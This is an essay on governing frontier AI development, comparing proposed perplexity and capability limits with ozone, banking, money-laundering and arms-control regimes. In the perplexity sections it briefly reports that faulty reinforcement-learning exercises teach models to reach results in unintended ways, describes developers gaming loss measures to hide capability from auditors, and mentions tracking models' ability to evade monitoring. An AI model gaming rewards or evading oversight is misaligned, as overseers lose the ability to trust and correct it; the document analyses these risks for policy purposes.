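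The missing number was probably more a symptom of the disagreement over forests than its cause. Governments disagreed about who should pay and who should decide, and adding a figure to the draft would not have settled that. Ozone was easier because a small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and rich countries agreed to pay part of the cost for poorer ones. Forests, by contrast, support the livelihoods of hundreds of millions of people, and farmland has no substitute.

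### Responsible Care: a promise about procedures

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to join its programme and accept ten principles and six codes. The codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company could arguably satisfy it by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year. The association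 could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time researchers studied the programme.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The codes gave the researchers nothing to measure, so they used the reports on toxic releases that American factories have had to file since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members at any time.

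They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the smallest spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the second. Then they estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release in each year, and scored every factory by how far it was above or below that level.

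Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm but more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement.

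The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. A company looking only at its own progress could easily have credited the program for a decline that happened across the industry.

King and Lenox noted several limits to their study. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The models explained only a little of the variation in improvement, partly because a factory's releases often drop all at once when it installs new equipment. The study also left out accidents and worker safety, where the codes might have done more.

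They thought the programme failed because companies could improve their reputations by joining without doing the work. They compared it with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, where a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors and once ordered a plant to shut down. The chemical industry later moved towards outside checks. In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme verified by third parties. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checks among the features of programmes that work.

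Like the original Responsible Care codes, the White House Accord lists procedures but doesn't specify the level of risk they must achieve. Its external auditors are an improvement on self-grading. They can confirm that a company followed its procedures, but they have no common standard for how safe its models should be.

### Counting computation

A numerical AI rule needs a measurable quantity. Legislators have so far mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training compute determines which developers fall under laws such as California's SB 53.

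A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure before training and check it afterwards from the number of chips and hours used, so a compute threshold is easier to apply than one based on tests of the finished model.

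Compute measures the effort put into training a model, and better methods reduce the effort needed. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and a fixed limit would miss models it was meant to cover. This has already happened to some extent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

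Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned laws assumed models improve through larger pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Companies were starting to get better results from models that reason longer about each answer, and a limit on pretraining would miss those improvements. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so legislators now have to allow for both kinds of progress.

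### Thresholds written in words

The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are more directly tied to the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas in which a model could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons. A rule based on such a threshold would regulate models by what they can do, regardless of how their developers trained them.

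But none of these thresholds is a number, so someone has to judge whether a test result means a model has crossed one. The Montreal negotiators had an agreed figure for the damage each chemical did per kilogram, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm a model's answers about viruses could do.

Companies can also test only for dangers they have thought of. This is one of the main arguments for a more general measure.

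### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

To measure perplexity, testers show a model unseen text and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower perplexity. For example, if a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/4 in another, the two losses are 0.69 and 1.39, the average is 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.8 options.

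OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it measured the loss on internal computer code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks the necessary pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

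OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits" on development, based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They would define that standard in advance, for example as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

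The proposal has the same form as the Seoul promise to stop development when risks become intolerable. It would replace each company's own threshold with a shared figure and state a condition for resuming, which Anthropic's current pauses lack. Its first version resembles the Montreal draft before the Executive Director inserted the figures.

### The case against a perplexity limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

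His main objection is that loss describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

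| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

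A limit on pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so a badly designed exercise can teach it to get them in ways its developers did not intend. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a summary of the post, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

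Kaplan argues that a developer could also game the measure by making its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example in which a developer trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and because perplexity depends on the logarithm of that probability, a single Z in the test makes it infinite. The model would pass any limit while remaining extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out what its developer had hidden. Carmakers faced a similar temptation to game laboratory tests.

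Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. The average loss is 1.0 if the passage is split into 1,300 tokens but 0.81 if it is split into 1,600, so the company using more tokens appears much closer to the limit. Each company also currently tests its models on its own private text.

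### How strong the objections are

Comparison is probably the easiest problem to solve. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes the effect of how a company splits text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one test set for everyone. These steps would make different companies' models comparable, as the damage weights did for different CFCs.

A limit on loss would still be less clearly tied to harm than a limit on CFCs, because a kilogram of CFC-113 does a known amount of damage, while nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki acknowledged this, and also that losses are hard to compare, that the measure leaves out later training, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. He treats the uncertainty as a reason for a limit, since the dangerous ability may be one that no company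 is testing for.

The objection about reinforcement learning is stronger, and OpenAI's history supports it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the company's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. The scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in those three years, though it would catch more of today's progress.

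Larsen and colleagues also raise a problem they call overhang. Under a limit on finished models, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or it broke the limit, and so could a thief who stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal on balance, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but OpenAI does not name one in its essay.

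Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Compared with loss, these measures are closer to what worries people about the pace of AI, but each involves more judgement. For example, a company would have to decide how much credit to give AI when a researcher has an idea and a model does the rest.

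Others would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what such a limit would cover. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Companies could not escape it by relabelling their work, but it would also restrict safety research. Exempting safety work would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety. Westover and Sheffield accept exemptions but would rather count too much than too little.

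A rule that limits both loss and the capability score looks more promising than one based on any single figure. A developer that reached either limit would have to stop. With limits of 0.88 for loss and 145 for the capability score, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. A developer could no longer avoid the rule by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, although it might still find ways to lower its capability score in tests.

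The first numerical limits for frontier AI would almost certainly be wrong, as the Montreal Protocol's were. The ozone treaty survived its early errors because its parties regularly assessed the science and could vote to tighten the limits, even for countries that objected. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve and a list of things to measure, but neither has proposed a way to bind a company to a limit it voted against.

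## Delegation: how financial standards came to be enforced

Committees with no legal authority have written financial standards that now bind banks and governments that never voted on them. The standards became binding because national regulators, foreign banks and others had the power to enforce them and a reason to do so. For frontier AI, several bodies write standards or test models, but few can enforce anything.

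### The 8% rule

In 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee of bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. The committee's conclusions "do not have, and were never intended to have, legal force", according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership*. The committee expects each country's authorities to carry them out in whatever way suits their own system.

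When Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in the early 1980s, the committee worried that large banks had too little capital. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. It also costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a country that demanded more capital put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. An AI developer that is more careful than its rivals faces the same problem.

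The Basel Capital Accord of July 1988 set a common minimum:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

An ordinary company loan has a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 million needs 8 million of capital. Home mortgages have half that weight, so 100 million of them needs 4 million. A bank that holds both needs 12 million. If it has exactly that much and loses 5 million on the company loan, it has 7 million of capital left. Its remaining loans require 11.6 million, so it must raise another 4.6 million or lend less.

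The weights were crude. A loan to a weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier borrower.

### Two regulators go first

The Accord grew out of a deal between the United States and Britain. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) describes how the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a definition of capital, a system of risk weights and a formula for each bank's minimum capital. Most of the world's large banks wanted to do business in New York and London. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the scheme with minor changes because they feared that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in those two centres.

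The committee's members didn't need a treaty, because they already had power over banks at home. An American law of 1983 let regulators set minimum capital levels and order a bank to meet them, and in 1989 the regulators wrote the 8% minimum into their rules. The European Community put the same figure into a directive that year, which its members had to turn into national law. The Accord still had no legal force, but a bank in New York or Frankfurt that ignored the 8% minimum was now breaking the law of its own country. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, and in September 1993 the committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's international banks had done so.

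Countries outside the Group of Ten also followed the Basel standards, though they had no duty to. Simmons cites a 1994 survey of 129 countries in which all had some kind of capital requirement and 92% reported using risk weights like Basel's. The governor of Australia's central bank said there was "considerable [market] pressure on others to follow", because banks from countries that didn't follow might look inferior. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds similar motives in poorer countries, where banks and regulators want a good reputation with foreign investors and regulators, and politicians want foreign capital.

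### Late and partial adoption

Adopting the rule was sometimes slow and expensive. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia's banks had so little capital that the authorities planned to phase in the rule, with a minimum of 4% by the end of 1998, 8% a year later and 10% by the end of 2000. Simmons reports that this was estimated to cost nearly 15% of the country's annual output.

Richer countries found quieter ways to weaken the standard. From 1996, the committee let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against market risks, and the revised framework of 2004, Basel II, extended this to loans. If a bank's model gave the company loan a weight of 30% instead of 100%, the bank needed 2.4 million of capital for it instead of 8 million. The committee later found "a worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations, according to the Bank for International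 Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. In 2017 it required banks using their own models to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted total that the standard method would give. No similar minimum applies to the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

For more than twenty years, the committee had no regular way to check whether its members' laws matched its standards. In 2012 it began peer reviews, in which supervisors from other countries examine a member's rules and publish their findings. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's capital rules, and many members tightened their rules during the review.

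The European Union was less willing to change its rules. In December 2014, the reviewers rated them "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because they exempted many derivatives contracts from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. Foreign regulators and investors might have shunned a small country's banks over such a grade, but European banks were too important to shun.

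### Lists of money-laundering havens

Money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from, gives governments the opposite incentive. Strict rules against it drive away customers who want secrecy, whereas strict capital rules may attract customers who want a safe bank. Simmons reports that bankers in Liechtenstein saw even a mild duty to report suspicious activity as a threat to the country's competitiveness.

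The United States first tried to impose its rules alone. A 1988 law told the Treasury to negotiate agreements under which foreign banks would record cash deposits above $10,000. If a bank refused, the president could cut it off from the American payments system. The threat had little effect. The Treasury opposed it, and American officials feared that other countries would retaliate or build their own payment systems.

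In 1989, rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, and a year later it issued forty recommendations. Governments were to make laundering drug money a crime, give themselves the power to seize criminal profits, and ban anonymous accounts. The recommendations have no legal force, so the task force relies on mutual evaluation, in which a team from other member countries examines a government's laws and efforts against money laundering, and then the full membership assesses them. Penalties for members range from a critical letter to expulsion. Turkey, for several years the only member that hadn't made money laundering a crime, changed its law under this pressure.

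The task force also put pressure on countries outside its membership. In 1996 it publicly condemned a Seychelles law that promised anonymity and immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments. In June 2000 it published a list of fifteen uncooperative jurisdictions: Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines, Russia and nine small island jurisdictions. The task force urged financial institutions to avoid doing business in places with seriously inadequate laws.

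The list had a clear effect on legislation. In 2001 the task force added eight countries but removed the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama after they passed new laws. By October 2006 all 23 listed places had made enough changes to be removed. The political scientist Julia Morse studied the lists published since 2010 and found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime as the task force recommends. But a country can pass a law without enforcing it, so the task force now grades how well a country's system works separately from what its laws require.

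The evidence on money flows is mixed. Robert Kudrle found in 2009 that the early blacklists had no large or consistent effect on bank investment in tax havens. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national output when the task force put a country on its "grey list". The two studies cover different lists and periods, and investors may have other reasons to leave a country when it is listed. Governments that expect to lose the most have the strongest reason to change their laws before investors react, so the threat of losing business could have changed laws even where little money moved.

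### The rating agencies' code

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the grade. Several agencies rated the energy company Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Three years later, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a forum of market regulators, published a voluntary code of conduct. It called on agencies to manage conflicts of interest, protect analysts from commercial pressure and disclose how their past ratings had performed. An agency that departed from the code only had to explain why.

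In 2006 the European Commission decided that the code made a new law unnecessary and asked a committee of European regulators to monitor how agencies applied the code. The regulators reported that the agencies largely complied. Meanwhile, the agencies were giving top grades to securities built from risky American mortgages. A commission set up by Congress later found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The European regulators had mostly compared the agencies' written policies with the code, which could not show whether the ratings were sound.

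The forum tightened its code in May 2008, but by then the Commission had lost confidence in self-regulation. In September 2009 the EU adopted Regulation 1060/2009, which requires rating agencies to register, rotate their analysts and disclose their methods, and forbids them to advise the companies they rate. Many of these legal duties had been recommendations in the code.

The regulation also made registration valuable to rating agencies, because European banks may use a rating to calculate their capital requirements only if the agency is registered in the EU or has equivalent approval. Under Basel II's standard method, a company bond with a very high rating had a risk weight of 20%, and an unrated one had a risk weight of 100%. A bank holding 100 million of such a bond needed 1.6 million of capital if the rating counted and 8 million if it didn't.

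Since 2011, a single EU authority has supervised credit rating agencies, with the power to inspect them, fine them and withdraw their registration. In 2019 it fined three companies in the Fitch group about €5 million in total over conflicts of interest.

### Why governments and banks complied

Simmons attributes the spread of financial standards to the power of the dominant markets, above all the American one. The United States sets a rule for its own reasons and is unlikely to reverse it if others object. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether the United States suffers if they don't.

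| Standard | Do other countries gain by copying it? | Does the dominant market suffer if they don't? | What mainly spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | Market pressure, with technical help from Basel |
| Money laundering | No | Yes | Political pressure, through the Financial Action Task Force |
| Company accounts for share listings | Yes | Very little | Market pressure, with little role for international bodies |

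Accounting is the simplest case of market pressure. A foreign company that wanted to list its shares in New York had to restate its accounts under American rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz did so for 1993, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Other German companies followed because they wanted American investors too.

On this view, most of the convergence in financial rules came from smaller countries adjusting to decisions that others had made, rather than from cooperation for mutual benefit. Some of them would have preferred no new rule at all. In 1998, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors made a similar argument about Basel, that American politicians wanted foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, to bear the same costs as American banks.

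*Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (Brummer, 2010) puts more weight on how financial regulators deal with each other. Their commitments are non-binding, but regulators who meet repeatedly have reputations to protect, international bodies can expose countries that fall behind, and markets may punish them. This helps explain why people rely on rules that are technically voluntary. Brummer also sees structural flaws in this system that the World Trade Organization largely avoids.

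In *Making the Case for Soft Law*, a review of Brummer's later book, Bratton (2012) accepts that reputation constrains regulators but doubts how much, having seen managers abandon reputations built over decades once their incentives changed. The EU's response to its poor grade supports that doubt. Simmons's account better fits the record of who had to follow whom, while Brummer's helps explain why the Group of Ten's regulators kept working through a committee that couldn't compel them. In both accounts, a government or bank that ignores the standard risks losing business.

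### What the AI bodies may decide

The bodies that now set or check AI standards are easier to compare if we separate the kinds of authority they have. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) identifies eight kinds that states may give to international bodies, including the authority to make rules, settle disputes, monitor and enforce, set agendas, and do research and give advice. These kinds of authority also exist in national and private bodies.

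| Body | What it may decide | Main kind of authority | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its own membership and the practices it recommends | Research and advice | Possibly its membership |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its guidance and its judgement of models it tests | Research and advice | Nothing automatically |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its research and its judgement of models it tests | Research and advice | Nothing automatically |
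| Technical standards bodies | The text of voluntary standards | Agenda-setting, or rule-making where a law relies on the text | In the EU, an easier way to show compliance with some rules |
| White House task force | Its own agenda and the deadlines it asks companies to accept | Agenda-setting, with some monitoring | The administration's goodwill |

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the frontier AI companies have to an industry association. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It publishes recommended practices but cannot fine a member or stop a release. An expelled member would be embarrassed but could still sell its models to the same customers. The chemical industry's association had the same problem when it ran Responsible Care.

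The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST's AI work as developing "guidance and frameworks". The consulting firm EY reports that in May 2026 several leading developers voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to frontier models before release. Soon afterwards, a presidential order formalised the opportunity for such reviews. The administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order because White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation.

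CAISI can also publish unfavourable findings. In September 2025 it reported that models from China's DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. This was a little like putting a country on the Financial Action Task Force's list. But banks that deal with listed countries face questions from their own regulators, while nobody has a comparable duty to avoid a model that CAISI criticises.

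The **UK AI Security Institute** is part of the British technology ministry. Like CAISI, it isn't a regulator, and it tests models with the developers' agreement. It can warn a company or the British government about a dangerous model, but only the company can decide to delay the model's release. The institute's influence comes from its technical skill and from ministers who might act on its advice.

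**Technical standards bodies** can get their standards into law more directly. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Private auditors certify companies against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard covers a company's procedures and sets no limit on how dangerous its models may be, so a certificate is little evidence that a particular model is safe to release.

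Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. It may prove compliance in another way, but that is usually harder. The standards bodies' main work under the Act concerns uses such as hiring and medical devices, while the EU's AI Office enforces separate duties for general-purpose models. World trade rules also generally require governments to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, so the people who write those standards can influence laws they have no power to pass.

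### The White House task force

The task force that set the December deadlines has more political power than any other American body on the list, but its authority is vague. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

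According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has no stated legal powers of its own, although its warning sounds like a regulator's order.

Some of the task force's members have legal powers in their other jobs. Duball noticed that in September, when President Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission. Five days later, he named the commission's chairman as one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, whether or not they signed the Accord. So the task force could become more than a forum if its members used their own agencies' powers to support it.

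Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. If it did, the task force's deadlines might resemble Basel's, which national regulators could enforce. Until then, the task force lacks legal authority, much like the Basel Committee, but has no national rules to make up for it.

### What a Basel for AI would need

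A Basel-style committee for AI would, in principle, be easy to set up. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models together, and in 2024 governments launched an international network of such institutes. The American and British institutes could agree on a common test for biological or cyber risks, as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a definition of capital.

Adoption would be the hard part. The two central banks' deal mattered because regulators in both countries could impose capital rules on their own banks, and because foreign banks needed access to New York and London. Neither AI institute can order a domestic developer to meet a standard or keep a foreign one out of the market. Congress and the British Parliament would first have to give some agency the kind of power that American bank regulators received in 1983.

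Even then, it isn't clear which of Simmons's patterns would apply to AI. If hospitals, banks and other large customers refused to buy models that failed a respected test, developers elsewhere would want to pass it, much as Australian banks wanted to meet the Basel standard. But if customers mostly wanted the most capable model at the lowest price, a country with loose rules could attract developers, as secrecy attracted depositors to Liechtenstein. The dominant countries would then have to use political pressure, backed by something they could withhold from that country.

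Cloud companies are one group that could enforce AI safety standards, much as banks enforce those of the Financial Action Task Force. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which many developers rent from a few cloud companies. Those companies could refuse to serve a developer that an official reviewer had listed as unsafe. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models and have invested in other developers, so they might lose money by cutting off a partner or be suspected of using safety as an excuse to cut off a rival. A government would probably have to require them to act on the list, and an independent body would have to decide who belonged on it.

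## Monitoring: what arms control shows about checking promises

Before an independent body could list an AI developer as unsafe, it would have to find out what the developer was doing. Governments have the same problem with weapons. Since the 1920s they have promised each other to stop building, testing or selling particular kinds of weapons, and the hardest part of negotiating has often been deciding who may inspect whose factories and bases.

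### Why rivals refuse inspection

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would secretly cheat. A government could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival's inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments often refuse because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who can check that a military base holds no banned missiles can also see how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

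In their model, one side might arm while the other watches. An agreement lasts only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the watching side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

A simplified version shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose a country that secretly tries to build a new weapon has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. Success would leave it 60 units better off than having no agreement, and each year's attempt leaves it 1 unit worse off, so the expected gain from a year of trying is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 units more than having none. The country loses those 10 units if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors catch the attempt first. If monitors catch a share t of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10. Cheating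 no longer benefits the country when this loss reaches 5, so monitors must catch at least 44% of these attempts.

Suppose satellites and spies catch only 30% of violations. Inspections could raise that figure, but they would also expose the inspected country's secrets. If that country can safely allow enough inspection to reach 60%, any level between 44% and 60% suits both sides. If it can safely go no higher than 40%, no agreement is possible, although both sides would be better off with one.

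Governments can limit a weapon without inspectors if they can see it from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its stocks of war material were.

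Refusing inspection can also look like guilt. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed its weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

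### Nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how well a secret nuclear test could be detected. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). That autumn, under matching promises rather than a treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban.

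Underground tests were the main obstacle, because seismometers could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit some suspicious sites. It asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. It later thought eight to ten would be enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

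The Soviet Union offered three visits in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It suggested two or three again at the end of 1962, but by July 1963 it refused even one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His government had vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

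The trade-off does not explain why the moratorium collapsed. American officials worried about secret Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, in a broadcast on 30 August 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. After three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. Each side could immediately detect the other's atmospheric tests, but a country that broke the moratorium faced no penalty except its rivals' tests. The Soviet military wanted to test, the two countries were in a crisis over Berlin, and France had never joined the moratorium.

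The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, credit it with greatly reducing radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme. Public pressure for a complete ban also weakened once the most visible explosions had stopped.

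Better detection doesn't explain the timing of the treaty. In September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning them. The Soviet Union refused, but it accepted a similar ban less than two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought it and the United States close to nuclear war. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) starts with why adversaries do or do not negotiate, then considers how to make an agreement enforceable. The test ban supports that order, since the two governments first had to want a treaty, although monitoring determined which tests it could cover.

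### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A government review had found that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage, so the country was giving up little.

Britain then proposed an international ban. Its draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect three years later.

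The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western governments suspected this, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale from insiders. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, identifies the first major defector as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes and left in October 1989. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. That year President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the programme had continued until March 1992 (*Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*).

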